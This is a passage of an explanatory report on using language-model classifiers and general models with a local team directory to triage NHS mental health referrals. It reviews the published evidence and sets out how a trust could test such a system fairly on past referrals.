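The last method also joins the documents but then cuts them into segments of up to 512 tokens. RoBERTa processes the segments together as a batch, and the program puts the results back in order. The program then gives each token a separate weight for each team, so "hallucinations" might count heavily towards the psychosis team and very little towards the eating disorders team. It can also use these weights to highlight the words that contributed most. On the researchers' graphics processor, this method could handle about 12,000 tokens, enough to read roughly nine in ten records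 whole.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without pretraining on Oxford notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over documents | 0.935 | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| One text, cut at 512 tokens | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.772 |
| One text, cut at 4,096 tokens (Clinical-Longformer) | 0.975 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.924 | Not applicable |
| Segments processed together | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.922 |

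The segment method was the most accurate, with about 81 errors in 4,272 referral episodes. Cutting the text at 512 tokens produced about 111 errors. The small difference suggests that the newest page or so of a record held most of the information the classifier used. The vote was the least accurate and took about seven times as long as the segment method. F1 is lower than accuracy in every row, probably because it gives each team equal weight while older adults' teams supplied a large share of the cases.

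These scores measure agreement with the 14-day rule, and separate tests are needed to find out whether they would hold at the moment of triage. The researchers did all the training and testing on one Nvidia Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a trust doesn't need expensive hardware for this design.

They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that needs less computation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If a block of weights forms a table W with 768 rows and 768 columns, ordinary training adjusts all 589,824 numbers. LoRA instead learns two smaller tables, B and A, and uses W + BA. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain only 12,288 numbers. In the Oxford model, LoRA reduced the trainable weights from 125 million to 0.8 million, and F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.924.

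### What pretraining on local notes added

Before training the classifier, the researchers trained RoBERTa further on a separate sample of Oxford notes, using its original task of predicting hidden words. This step needs no labels and adapts the model to the way NHS staff write. In a companion paper, Taylor and colleagues give examples of this writing, such as "#" for a broken bone and "bds" for twice a day, and note that the clinical text in public datasets is mostly American and closer to ordinary prose.

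Taylor and colleagues call the benefit of adaptation for triage marginal. That is fair for the segment method, where F1 rose by 0.016, but F1 rose by 0.150 when the classifier's input was limited to 512 tokens. Familiarity with local language seems to matter more when there is less text to work from, as with a patient the trust has never treated. In the companion paper, adapted models beat their general-purpose starting point on all three healthcare datasets. These results come from small models of RoBERTa's generation, so they are weak evidence about how much a large 2026 model would gain.

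The researchers could not share the trained weights, because language models can leak or even reproduce passages from their training data. Removing names from the notes reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since an unusual life story can still identify a person. The risk applies both to the model pretrained on Oxford notes and to any LoRA correction trained on Oxford referrals. Another trust therefore cannot download the Oxford classifier and would have to repeat the work on its own records, which it would need to do anyway to train a model on its own teams' practice.

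Some classifiers transfer between hospitals. *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage* describes Dutch models that read GPs' letters and predict whether a patient has rheumatoid arthritis, osteoarthritis or fibromyalgia. The models for individual diagnoses performed well across several hospitals. A diagnosis means much the same in each hospital, whereas the meaning of "accepted by the psychosis team" depends on the team.

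### Why a list of team names is not enough

A general model already has a good deal of medical knowledge, but giving it only the names of the local teams may not be enough. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, using 39,375 real emergency cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki. Seven general models had to choose among 15 clinics, which the prompt listed without any criteria. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the doctors in 67.1% of cases.

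That model did well where the clinic's name describes its patients, with an F1 of 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics. It did badly on "Fast-Track" (0.24) and "Shock-Room" (0.19), which each hospital can define differently. Its F1 for orthopaedics was 0.02. The hospital has no dedicated orthopaedics department and handles only a few urgent cases, but the prompt did not include this information. Some records also lacked the vital signs that show how ill a patient is, so missing criteria do not fully explain the poor results.

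Access to more medical papers does not give a model the missing local facts. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) asked models to suggest three specialties for each of 2,000 American emergency cases. When one model had access to 30 million abstracts of medical papers, 77.3% of its suggestions matched the reference answers, compared with 78.9% without the abstracts. The same model also produced the reference answers, which probably inflated both scores.

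*Evidence, Logic, and Compliance* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest published design to a full directory, a system built for transfers between 37 hospital departments. Each department's entry includes criteria for transfer, unsuitable cases, signs of urgency and boundaries with other departments. One component checks possible recommendations against these entries. For example, if a patient with lung cancer has dangerously low blood oxygen, the urgency rule takes priority and the patient goes to intensive care instead of oncology.

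Peng and colleagues report that their system outperformed general models on the records of 952 inpatients. But each test case offered only four departments, the correct one and three chosen at random. Telling a psychosis team from a community mental health team is much harder than telling oncology from a randomly chosen department. OpenAI's general model GPT-5 wrote the system's entries from medical literature and Wikipedia, and clinicians checked only a tenth of them. A trust could reuse their headings, but its own teams would have to supply the content.

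### What happened when the prompt included triage rules

The best evidence that written rules help comes from a study that tested sorting referrals by urgency but did not test choosing a team. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) tested 23 general models on 20 referral letters invented by a rheumatologist. Four rheumatologists independently sorted the letters into five categories, from "within a day" to "within 12 months", and then agreed on reference answers. For eight letters, they accepted either of two neighbouring categories as correct.

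Each model graded every letter three times with a short prompt and three times with a longer one that set out the triage policy and listed example conditions for most categories. Larger models tended to be more accurate with the short prompt, but this advantage disappeared with the longer one, and the standard deviation of accuracy between models fell from about 12 percentage points to about 5. The best models matched the specialists on 18 of the 20 letters, but some models still rated patients as less urgent than the specialists had.

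Roberts suggests that the larger models could infer a triage policy for themselves, while the smaller ones needed it written down. If so, a trust with a good directory may not need the most expensive model. However, the longer prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so the study cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the instruction. The test also used only 20 letters, so a score of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

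The longer prompt also told the models to be "ruthless" in ignoring pain and the psychological and social effects of illness. A rheumatology service might defend this as a way to reserve early appointments for patients at risk of organ damage. In a mental health service, the same instruction would make the models ignore most of the reasons for referral. Because any such rule is clinical policy, the clinician who approves the target label should also approve the prompt and directory.

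Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, found much lower agreement. Two oculoplastic surgeons, who treat the eyelids, tear ducts and eye socket, sorted 100 invented referrals into four levels of urgency. Five general models then sorted the same referrals with a single concise prompt. The models chose the same level as the surgeons in 24% to 41% of cases. The study did not compare prompts, so it does not show whether more detailed rules would have helped.

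The paper concludes that the models were too cautious, but its figures conflict. ChatGPT 5.5 reportedly rated only 8 of the 100 patients as less urgent than the surgeons did. Yet the paper also gives the model's sensitivity for urgent cases as 76.1%, and the accompanying figures imply about 71 urgent cases, so it would have missed about 17. Swapped labels in either table would explain this. Depending on which table is wrong, the models were either too cautious or too likely to miss urgent cases, so a service should not rely on this study to determine which way they err.

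### What invented referrals cannot show

The person who invents a referral usually has an answer in mind and includes the facts that lead to it. A real GP may leave out the deciding fact, or that fact may be in a six-year-old note that contradicts the letter. Neither the rheumatology study nor the oculoplastic one required a model to search a long record. Sets of invented referrals also tend to cover the full range of cases evenly, so they can't show how many errors a service would see in an ordinary week.

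Testing a model on tidy letters can also miss its sensitivity to wording. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the text of clinical scenarios without changing the medical situation, and compared models with practising physicians across more than 6,000 scenarios. Changes of gender and tone affected the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. The models were also more likely than the physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and the alterations made them more likely still to do so.

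The format of a referral also causes errors. *RAPTOR*, by Abioye, Ashraf and colleagues, a project involving University Hospitals Birmingham and NHS England, tested two models on extracting information from 111 synthetic colorectal cancer referrals, some with handwriting and tick boxes. GPT-4o-Mini was 94.8% accurate overall, but that average includes easy fields such as telephone numbers. Its accuracy was 82% for haemoglobin and 59% for iron deficiency anaemia. The software sometimes read a handwritten "Y" as "N". These are older models, but a trust that receives scanned letters should still test extraction separately, because even a perfect directory cannot correct a misread fact.

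### Tests on real referral letters

Research on real outpatient referrals mostly predates current models. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies up to February 2024 that compared language software with ordinary triage. Three came from the UK, and in one of these a program that judged the urgency of 413 spinal surgery referrals identified only 49% of the urgent ones. Only one of the ten tools was in use at a working hospital, in Chile. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* (Foley, Hession and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a further review that will include large language models.

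The most relevant recent UK test used 50 real advice and guidance requests to neurologists at University College London Hospital. The researchers ran MedGemma 4B, a small medical model with publicly available weights, on the hospital's own infrastructure. *Large Language Model Performance in UK Advice & Guidance* reports that GPs and neurologists who did not know the source of each reply judged 82% of the model's replies correct, compared with 84% of the specialists'. But 10% of the model's replies received worryingly low scores, while none of the specialists' did.

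The neurology model wrote advice but did not choose a team. A search in early December 2026 found no published test in which a general model used a local directory to route real NHS referrals to specialist teams. The evidence for the directory design therefore comes from related tasks, and a trust that adopts it will have to test it directly on its own referrals.

### Where the patient data goes

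A trust can run a model on its own machines, in a private area of a commercial cloud, or through a supplier's service. The London hospital kept its small neurology model in-house. Oxford used a private virtual machine on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and stored the records alongside it. Large commercial models can run in similar arrangements. *Factors and determinants of primary care to tertiary care referrals in Singapore* sorted referral notes with a health system's in-house assistant, which uses a Claude model hosted on AWS.

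NHS policy permits commercial cloud hosting. NHS England's *NHS cloud policies and guidance*, last edited in January 2026, describes public cloud as the right choice in most cases. NHS England's *NHS and social care data* allows organisations to store confidential patient information there if they apply the required safeguards. The same guidance records a 2017 decision to bring cloud services and data back to UK regions, with senior approval needed for hosting elsewhere. Ahmed (2025) states in a ministerial answer, *NHS: Databases*, that contracts for the NHS Federated Data Platform, a national system for connecting health data, include a data residency requirement that covers AI processing.

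Approval of a general office tool does not extend to triage. NHS England's guidance *Microsoft 365 Copilot* prohibits staff from using that assistant for clinical decisions or to determine care pathways, so a clinician should not paste a referral into it and ask which team should take it. Roberts reached all 23 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies. That was reasonable for letters about invented patients, but a trust should not copy this set-up, because it needs to know exactly which company will process a real letter, and where.

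Supplier-hosted models are often the simplest and cheapest option, according to the London guidance described in UKAuthority's *New framework for NHS use of AI in London*, but they may limit how a trust can monitor them. Some suppliers now train models on NHS data. OneAdvanced (2026) announced a UK model trained on patients' online requests to GP practices, with names and other direct identifiers replaced. TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026) reports that the model outperformed a control group of GPs and several general models. These results come from the supplier and concern primary care requests, not specialist referrals.

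Sending a referral to a general model does not by itself change the model's weights, but the supplier may keep a copy or use it in later training unless the contract forbids this. The contract should state where the supplier processes and backs up data, how long it keeps prompts and answers, and who can read them. If the trust later trains a general model on its own records, it faces the same risk as the Oxford researchers that the model will memorise patient data, so it should protect the new weights as it would the records.

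### One referral after an age limit changes

Suppose an older adults' team has always taken patients aged 65 or over. From 1 April it takes patients aged 70 or over, or of any age if dementia is suspected, and the community mental health team sees everyone else. On 10 April a GP refers a 67-year-old man with a first episode of severe depression. The GP writes that his memory is normal.

The Oxford classifier cannot recommend a community team, so suppose the trust has trained one that can. Almost all the 67-year-olds in its training data went to the older adults' team, so it would probably recommend that team with high confidence. Its output would not show that the rule had changed nine days earlier.

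Waiting for new examples would take too long. Under the 14-day rule, even the first referrals after the change have no label until mid-April, and a few dozen new cases would have little influence among thousands of old ones. It would be quicker to find past patients aged 65 to 69 without suspected dementia, change their labels to the community team, and retrain the model. Clinicians would need to check a sample, because the record may not clearly show whether anyone suspected dementia. The trust should switch off recommendations for patients aged 65 to 69 until it has tested the new version.

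With a directory, a member of staff edits the entries for both teams and adds the date of the change. The next prompt contains the new limit, and the model should recommend the community team. This has to be tested, because the model may fall back on the usual convention that older adults' services begin at 65. If someone updates only one entry, the two teams' criteria will conflict. The directory also has to specify which rule applies to a referral that arrived on 30 March but reached a clinician on 2 April.

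A small set of test letters can catch most of these mistakes. The trust could write letters for otherwise identical patients aged 64, 66, 69 and 70, with three versions for each age: one says memory is normal, one says dementia is suspected, and one does not mention memory. The rule determines the correct answer for each of these twelve letters, so invented cases are suitable here. The trust should run each letter several times, since a general model can give different answers to the same prompt.

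For a service starting now, the directory design is the better one to try first, because local rules change often and staff can read and correct a directory without retraining a model. The classifier costs little to run, cannot name a team outside its list, and can learn criteria that nobody has written down, so a trust with enough suitable records could test both designs on the same referrals. If the classifier correctly predicts that a team will refuse a patient who meets the directory's criteria, clinicians may have found an unwritten rule, which they can add to the directory or abolish.

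### What the assistant should return

For the 67-year-old, a useful answer would contain the following.

| Part of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| First choice | Community mental health team |
| Criterion applied | Under 70 with no suspected dementia; rule in force from 1 April |
| Evidence in the record | Date of birth; GP letter of 10 April, paragraph 2: "memory normal" |
| Second choice | Older adults' team, if an assessment raises a suspicion of dementia |
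| Missing information | No result from a memory test |

The ranking helps when two teams are plausible, but it can make an assistant seem more accurate than it is. In the American emergency study, at least one of the model's three suggestions was right in 88.6% of cases, while 78.9% of individual suggestions were right. A trust should therefore report how often the first choice is right separately from how often the right team appears anywhere in the list.

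Ordinary software should check the answer before a clinician sees it. In the Greek study, 2% to 10% of each model's outputs were unusable, some because they named clinics that did not exist. A program can reject any answer that names a team missing from the directory, and can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the record. It cannot detect whether the quotation is out of date or whether the next note contradicts it, so the answer should link to the full passage.

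The assistant also has to distinguish a negative finding from a missing one. "Memory normal" supports sending the referral to the community team, but a letter that does not mention memory leaves the criterion unresolved. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) includes a good example of a prompt for this. It tells the model to use only the supplied record, give the evidence for each judgement, and return an empty value where information is absent.

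If a missing fact could change the choice of team, the assistant should return "not enough information" and name the fact, so that a clinician can look for it or phone the GP. It should not rely on a general model's stated confidence to decide this. In the Birmingham study, DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence averaged 97% when extracting the result of a stool test used to detect bowel cancer, but it was right 92% of the time. A written rule is easier to check. Under such a rule, the assistant gives no first choice if the record lacks a fact that the directory requires.

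## Testing the model on past referrals

A trust can use invented letters to check whether an assistant applies a new age limit. To find out how many real patients the assistant would send to the wrong team, the trust has to run it on referrals that its clinicians have already handled and compare the recommendations with what happened. This retrospective test puts no patient at risk, because nobody acts on the output, but it is easy to run in a way that overstates the model's accuracy.

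### Freezing the assistant and choosing the referrals

The trust first fixes everything that could change an answer: the model version, the prompt, the settings, the software that checks the output and, for a classifier, the trained weights. If a supplier hosts the model, the trust needs the supplier to agree not to change the version during the test. The trust should also write down in advance which results would count as a pass, because people may be tempted to lower the pass mark after seeing the scores.

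The test referrals should come from a later period than any the developers used. A trust might train a classifier on referrals up to December 2025 and test it on those from February to June 2026. If it mixed all the years and picked test cases at random, the test would involve the same staff, clinic addresses and age limits as the training data. In use, the model will always be applied to a service somewhat newer than its training data. A general model may never have been trained on the trust's referrals, but the developers will have read some of them while adjusting the prompt, and those must stay out of the test too.

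In the Oxford study, Taylor and colleagues split the data by patient, so that all of one person's referrals went into either the training set or the evaluation set. This prevents the model from scoring well by recognising patients from its training data, but it does not test the model on referrals from a later period. The researchers also list no third set kept aside for final testing. They ended training when F1 stopped improving and tried three segment lengths. If they used the evaluation set to choose the stopping point and segment length, the reported scores are slightly too high.

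If the assistant uses a directory, the test should give it the entries that were in force when each referral arrived. For example, if an older adults' team raised its minimum age from 65 to 70 on 1 April, the test should apply the old minimum to a 67-year-old referred in March. If it used the new directory, the assistant could follow its instructions correctly and still disagree with the clinicians who handled the case.

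The test set should contain every kind of referral that the assistant would receive in use, including crises, refusals and patients who belong with a general community team. The Oxford evaluation set contained only referrals that one of five specialist teams had accepted, as defined by the 14-day rule. Suppose a single point of access receives 1,000 referrals, of which 400 belong with those five teams. A classifier that must always name one of the five, and is right for 98.1% of the 400, would route about 392 correctly. It would send the other 600 patients to the wrong team, so its accuracy across all 1,000 referrals would be 39%.

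### Rebuilding the record as it stood at triage

The assistant may read only what a clinician could have read at triage. Suppose the psychosis team receives the letter about the 22-year-old on 1 March and a clinician triages it at 3 p.m. on 3 March. The test input should contain the letter and whatever staff had entered in the record before then. It should leave out a note from 9 March describing a home visit by the psychosis team, because that would reveal the triage decision.

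The cut-off needs a time as well as a date, because a team can receive a referral and record its decision on the same day. The analyst should use the time when someone entered each note, not when the event it describes took place, since clinicians sometimes write up a visit days later. Many databases also keep only the latest value of structured fields such as address, diagnosis or responsible team, so an analyst who extracts them in June may give the model information that nobody had when the referral was made in March.

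Searching the inputs for the names of teams, clinicians and clinics will find many leaks. Some of these names can legitimately stay, because a GP may address a letter to the psychosis team and the clinician sees that address too. But a model could score well by copying the address. The trust should therefore compare the assistant with two crude rules: leaving every referral where it arrived, and sending everyone over 65 to the older adults' team. In Taylor's figures, 98% of referrals to older adults' teams stayed there, so the first rule would be hard to beat for that group.

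### What the Oxford model saw

The published accounts of the Oxford test differ on when the notes ended. In the 2024 preprint by Taylor and colleagues, the notes end at discharge, whereas in Taylor's thesis they end at the referral date. The abstract of the journal version, *Model development for bespoke large language models* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024), gives no cut-off.

Removing every note written after the referral would shorten many records and probably change the scores. Yet the preprint and the thesis both report 17,629 training episodes, 4,272 evaluation episodes, a median of 1,323 tokens, a mean of 6,420, and the same accuracy to three decimal places for every method. The thesis therefore does not appear to report a new, stricter experiment, and one of the two descriptions of the input is probably wrong.

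The length of the records suggests that they did not run to discharge. Taylor and colleagues found median lengths of 1,367 and 1,463 tokens for accepted and refused referrals, though the preprint's main text and appendix disagree about which figure belongs to which group. Refused referrals had closed within 14 days, while accepted patients might have stayed for months or years, so records that ran to discharge should be much longer for accepted patients.

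A diagram still in the thesis also supports the preprint, because it places the notes for each episode between referral and discharge. Taylor also demonstrated the model on invented notes that describe a memory clinic appointment, psychological testing and a home visit, which usually happen after a team has accepted someone. These notes are weaker evidence, because a clinician wrote them only as illustrations and such notes could come from an earlier period of care.

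For each referral, the model received a set of linked clinical notes, newest first, with a limit of about 12,000 tokens for the most accurate method. It is unclear whether those notes included any by the accepting team. If they did, the 98.1% accuracy partly measures how well the model identifies a team from notes that team wrote. This problem would have especially affected the version limited to 512 tokens, because it often received little beyond the newest notes.

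If the notes stopped at the referral date, 98.1% is a fairer measure of agreement with the 14-day rule, although a note entered later that day could still record the decision. Readers cannot estimate from the published results how much difference the later notes would make, so a trust should not use 98.1% to forecast accuracy at triage. Taylor describes the work as very early-stage and not fit for live clinical use.

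The Oxford researchers could settle the question by running the unchanged classifier twice on the same episodes, once with all the notes it originally received and once with only those entered before triage. They have released their code, so another trust should look for the date filter in it before reusing the design.

### Comparing the recommendations with outcomes and a panel

The trust now compares the frozen assistant's recommendations with records of what local teams did and with a local panel's judgements of what those teams should have done. It should report the two results separately, because a model that has learned a team's unfair habits will score well against the records but worse against a panel that rejects those habits.

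Each panel member should work alone from the same reconstructed record as the assistant, without seeing its recommendation. A clinician who sees a plausible recommendation may adopt it, and the test would then count the assistant's influence as accuracy. In their protocol for a review of AI referral triage, Foley and colleagues plan to record whether each study kept its reference judgements blind to the AI's output. Once the panel has submitted its answers, its members can grade how harmful each of the assistant's errors would have been.

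The panel will disagree about some referrals, and the trust should keep those in the results. Testing only the cases on which everyone agreed would remove the difficult ones and make the assistant look better than it is.

### How often clinicians agree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

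A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the rheumatology study by Roberts, pairs of the four specialists chose the same urgency level for an average of 68.3% of letters. Their kappa of 0.60 implies chance agreement of about 21.5%, since (0.683 − 0.215) ÷ (1 − 0.215) is roughly 0.60. All four specialists chose the same level for only half of the letters, but they were within one level of each other for 90%.

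In earlier work summarised by Roberts, clinicians who prioritised identical referrals typically disagreed about roughly a third of them, and training made little difference. In one rheumatology series, specialists changed the urgency of almost half the referrals after meeting the patients, and about one in six patients who proved to be urgent had been given too low a priority based on the letter. A panel that reads only letters will make some of the same mistakes, because discussion cannot reveal a symptom that the GP left out.

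Raw agreement can be high by chance when most cases belong to one category. The 2026 systematic review by Fung and colleagues includes an Irish program that classified requests for spinal scans as justified or unjustified. Its accuracy was 86% but its kappa was only 0.56, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of requests.

These studies measured agreement about urgency or the need for a scan, not about the choice of mental health team. Agreement about teams may be higher for older adults, because age decides the team in many cases, and lower for patients who might have either psychosis or severe anxiety. A trust can measure this agreement with its own panel of clinicians. To judge the assistant fairly, the trust can leave out one clinician at a time and check how often that clinician and the assistant each match the majority view of the others. If clinicians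 match the majority on 75% of referrals and the assistant does so on 73%, the assistant performs nearly as well as they do, even though 73% looks poor beside the Oxford score.

### What overall accuracy hides

Taylor and colleagues report 98.1% accuracy, or about 81 errors in 4,272 episodes. They give no results for individual teams, but their other figures show that the errors affected some teams more than others.

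Average recall weighted by the number of patients in each team always equals accuracy, because both divide the number of correct recommendations by the number of patients. The reported recall of 93.3% is lower than the accuracy, so it must be a different average, almost certainly one that gives all five teams equal weight. The five recalls would then add up to 4.665. If the model found every patient who belonged with the older adults' teams, the other four recalls would average (4.665 − 1) ÷ 4, or about 92%. Averaged over those four teams, the model would have missed about one patient in twelve, compared with one in 53 overall. The lowest of the four recalls may have been considerably below that average.

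Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate for a small team. Suppose 30 of a trust's 1,000 referrals should go to the perinatal team and the model sends six of them elsewhere. That is a fifth of the team's referrals, but those errors reduce overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Thirty referrals are too few to measure recall well. A model that finds 24 of 30 could have a true recall from about 63% to 91%. If it finds 160 of 200, the plausible range narrows to between 74% and 85%. The trust can collect a small team's referrals over a longer period and take a random sample of a large team's, then weight the results by each team's usual share of referrals when it calculates overall accuracy.

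The most useful result is a table with one row for each correct team and one column for each recommended team. It would show, for instance, whether the model recommended sending the six missed perinatal patients to a community team that could forward them quickly or to an eating disorders team with a long queue. Other specialties also need separate results. In a Brazilian study summarised by JUCM, an urgent care journal, an AI model's performance varied by specialty and was best in rheumatology.

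### Record length and patient groups

The Oxford researchers split the evaluation episodes into four groups by record length, with cut-offs at 128, 512 and 4,096 tokens. F1 was higher for longer records with every method. This could mean that a fuller history helps the model, but if the records included notes written after acceptance, longer records may also have contained more clues from the accepting team.

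Short records matter most at a single point of access, where a patient new to the trust may have only a GP's letter. These patients include people who have recently moved to England, young people with a first illness and people who have avoided services. If the model's accuracy differs between long and short records, it may therefore also differ between these groups and other patients.

The trust should keep information about patient groups beside the test data, even if the assistant never reads it, and calculate each team's recall for at least the following:

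- **Ethnicity**, with "not recorded" as a separate group, because leaving those patients out can hide a problem.
- **Age**, with attention to people near a team's age limit.
- **Deprivation**, which an analyst can estimate from the patient's postcode.
- **Language**, including whether the patient needs an interpreter and whether the referrer used one.
- **Learning disability**, including patients whose present problem has nothing to do with it.

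Taylor gives an invented example that would test the last of these. The patient was previously treated by a learning disability team, but the new note is about falls, grab rails and help at home, which could suit an older adults' team. A model that gives too much weight to the old notes would send the patient back to the learning disability team. Taylor also found that the Oxford classifier sometimes mixed up patients from these two services, because their histories can be similar.

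Many groups will be too small for a firm conclusion. A trust may have only 12 perinatal referrals in which the patient needed an interpreter, and a recall of 100% for those 12 would be weak evidence of how the model will perform on the next hundred. The report should give the number of patients and the range of plausible values, and clinicians should read every error in the smallest groups. The trust also needs panel judgements here, because comparing the model with past decisions cannot show whether it is repeating a team's past exclusions.

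None of the ten studies reviewed by Fung and colleagues examined whether performance differed between groups of patients, and the Oxford study could not examine this. A trust therefore has no published result to rely on when judging whether a model is fair in this task.

### Calibration and the cost of different errors

A classifier gives each team a probability. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 90% of the recommendations made with a probability of 0.9 will be right. The trust can check this by grouping recommendations with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with the proportion that were right. Suppose a group contains 200 recommendations with an average probability of 0.95, and 170 are right. The model is right 85% of the time in this group, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

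Calibration affects decisions about when the assistant should make no recommendation. With a threshold of 0.9, it would recommend a team only when it gave that team a probability of at least 0.9, and clinicians would sort the remaining referrals unaided. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but also fewer recommendations, so the trust should report both at each threshold. The Oxford results include no calibration figures.

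General models do not always provide usable probabilities, but a trust can identify unstable answers by running the same referral several times. Roberts separated answers that were correct on all three runs from those correct on only two. However, a model may give the same wrong answer on every run.

Two models with similar accuracy can expose patients to very different risks. In the following hypothetical test of 1,000 referrals, clinicians have weighted each type of error by the harm it is likely to cause.

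| Type of error | Weight | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with psychosis sent elsewhere | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Patient without psychosis sent to the psychosis team | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Older adult sent to the community team | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Total errors | | 19 | 30 |
| Total after weighting | | 97 | 75 |

Model A makes fewer errors, but model B does less harm under these weights. If the clinicians lower the weight for missed psychosis from 10 to 5, the totals become 57 for model A and 60 for model B, which puts model A slightly ahead. When a small change in one weight reverses the order of two models, the test has not shown that either is safer. The clinicians should therefore agree the weights before they see the results, and publish the unweighted counts as well.

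Urgency needs the same treatment. Roberts considers it safer to overrate a patient's urgency than to underrate it, because underrating can cause a harmful delay. That is true for the individual patient, but in a service with a fixed number of urgent appointments, each unnecessary one makes someone else wait. Foley and colleagues therefore plan to record both kinds of error and interpret them separately for each type of service.

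### What earlier studies found

Fung and colleagues screened 4,225 titles and abstracts to find their ten studies. Only two included prospective data, from testing the software on new referrals as they arrived. On a nine-level scale of readiness for clinical use, eight studies were at level 4, the prototype stage. One was at level 3, and the Chilean hospital's system was at level 7.

The reviewers judged risk of bias with PROBAST-AI, which covers how researchers chose participants and data, what information the model used, how they defined the outcome and how they analysed the results. A serious concern in any one area makes the overall rating high risk.

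| Part of the research | Low risk | Unclear risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the model (10 studies) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluating it on new data (2 studies) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most individual areas had a low or uncertain risk, as the review's abstract emphasises, but that emphasis makes the evidence sound stronger than the overall ratings suggest. All four high-risk studies had a serious problem in their analysis. Some test sets were also very small, with 52 eye referrals in one study, 75 brain scan requests in another and 100 spinal scan requests in a third.

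The program whose task was closest to recommending a team came from an American medical centre. It read appointment requests written by patients and chose among 28 specialties. The researchers tested it on 817 requests, comparing its choices with the specialties that clinicians had assigned and updated after the consultation. The reviewers rated the study's risk of bias as low. The program's F1 was 0.775, below the Oxford classifier's 0.938, but it had to choose among far more categories, so the scores do not show which was better designed.

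Researchers have published much more since the review's search ended in February 2024. The dataset *Extraction and appraisal workbook for a systematic review of large language models* covers 71 studies, published up to June 2026, of large language models that support diagnosis, triage or referral in primary care. These studies concern a patient's first contact with the health service, so they do not fill the gap in evidence about specialist teams.

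### A rheumatology test in the UK

One of the two prospective studies took place in the UK. According to Fung and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a program to identify inflammatory arthritis, a group of diseases in which early treatment can prevent lasting joint damage. One component was a language model that read referral letters and had been trained on 1,264 of them. Another used blood test results from 1,181 patients. The program combined their predictions, weighting each component according to its past performance.

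The researchers first tested the combined program on 79 past cases for which they had both letters and blood tests. They compared its answers with the diagnoses specialists made after seeing the patients. The F1 score was 0.83 and the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90. An AUC of 0.90 means that, given a randomly chosen patient with inflammatory arthritis and a randomly chosen patient without it, the program would give the first a higher score about 90% of the time.

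Fung and colleagues then ran a pilot in which the program and clinicians each predicted the diagnosis for 88 new referrals. The program's F1 was 0.81 (±0.08) and the clinicians' was 0.79 (±0.09). These results suggest that the two performed similarly, because the difference of 0.02 is much smaller than either margin, although Fung and colleagues write that the program outperformed the clinicians. They estimated that the program could save about eight hours of assessment a week, and clinicians gave it positive feedback.

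The study's strength is that it judged the program against diagnoses made in clinic. These do not depend on who accepted the referral, so the program could not score well just by copying past triage decisions. However, only patients seen in clinic receive such a diagnosis, which leaves out anyone whose referral the clinic refused. A mental health trust could use a similar method by asking clinicians, after the first assessment, which team the patient needed, but this would also leave out patients whose referrals were refused.

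### Why a second trust needs its own test

Fung and colleagues rated the risk of bias in the rheumatology pilot as unclear because the new referrals came from the same site as the training data. The program had worked for new patients, but the study could not show how well it would work with other GPs, letter templates or laboratory reports.

Suppose the model finds 80% of the patients who belong with a psychosis team and wrongly recommends that team for 2% of everyone else. Even if those rates stay the same, its results can change with the mix of patients.

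| | First trust | Second trust |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis team's patients per 1,000 referrals | 100 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations of that team | 80 | 24 |
| Wrong recommendations of that team | 18 | about 19 |
| Precision | 82% | 55% |

At the second trust, nearly half the patients sent to the psychosis team would not belong there. Clinicians might reasonably stop trusting the assistant, even though it scored well at the first trust.

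Services also differ in their referral rules, so the same patient may belong with a specialist team in one county and a community team in the next. Foley and colleagues treat performance as agreement with a particular reference in a particular service, and caution against assuming that it will transfer. A project described by the University of Oxford, which applied openly available language models to clinical databases in South Asia, supports their caution. Faisal Sultan, one of the team, said that models trained on global data introduced bias and performed inconsistently in the local setting. Accuracy improved when the team adapted the models with local data and clinicians.

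A second trust can reuse the first trust's analysis code, panel instructions and pass marks, but it must supply its own referrals, directory and panel. If the assistant fails the test there, the directory may be all that needs correcting. After correcting it, the trust should repeat the test on referrals it did not use to make the correction.

### Reporting the test

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a study should disclose so that readers can judge it. Three apply to retrospective tests of a triage assistant.

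TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model. Researchers using it should describe where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing information, how well the model was calibrated and how they addressed fairness between patient groups. It suits a locally trained classifier such as the Oxford one.

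TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant et al., 2025) adapts the checklist to large language models. Its additions include the exact model version, the prompts and settings, and how human assessors judged the output. A trust testing a general model with a directory should use TRIPOD-LLM and also publish the directory, or at least its structure and the dates of its entries.

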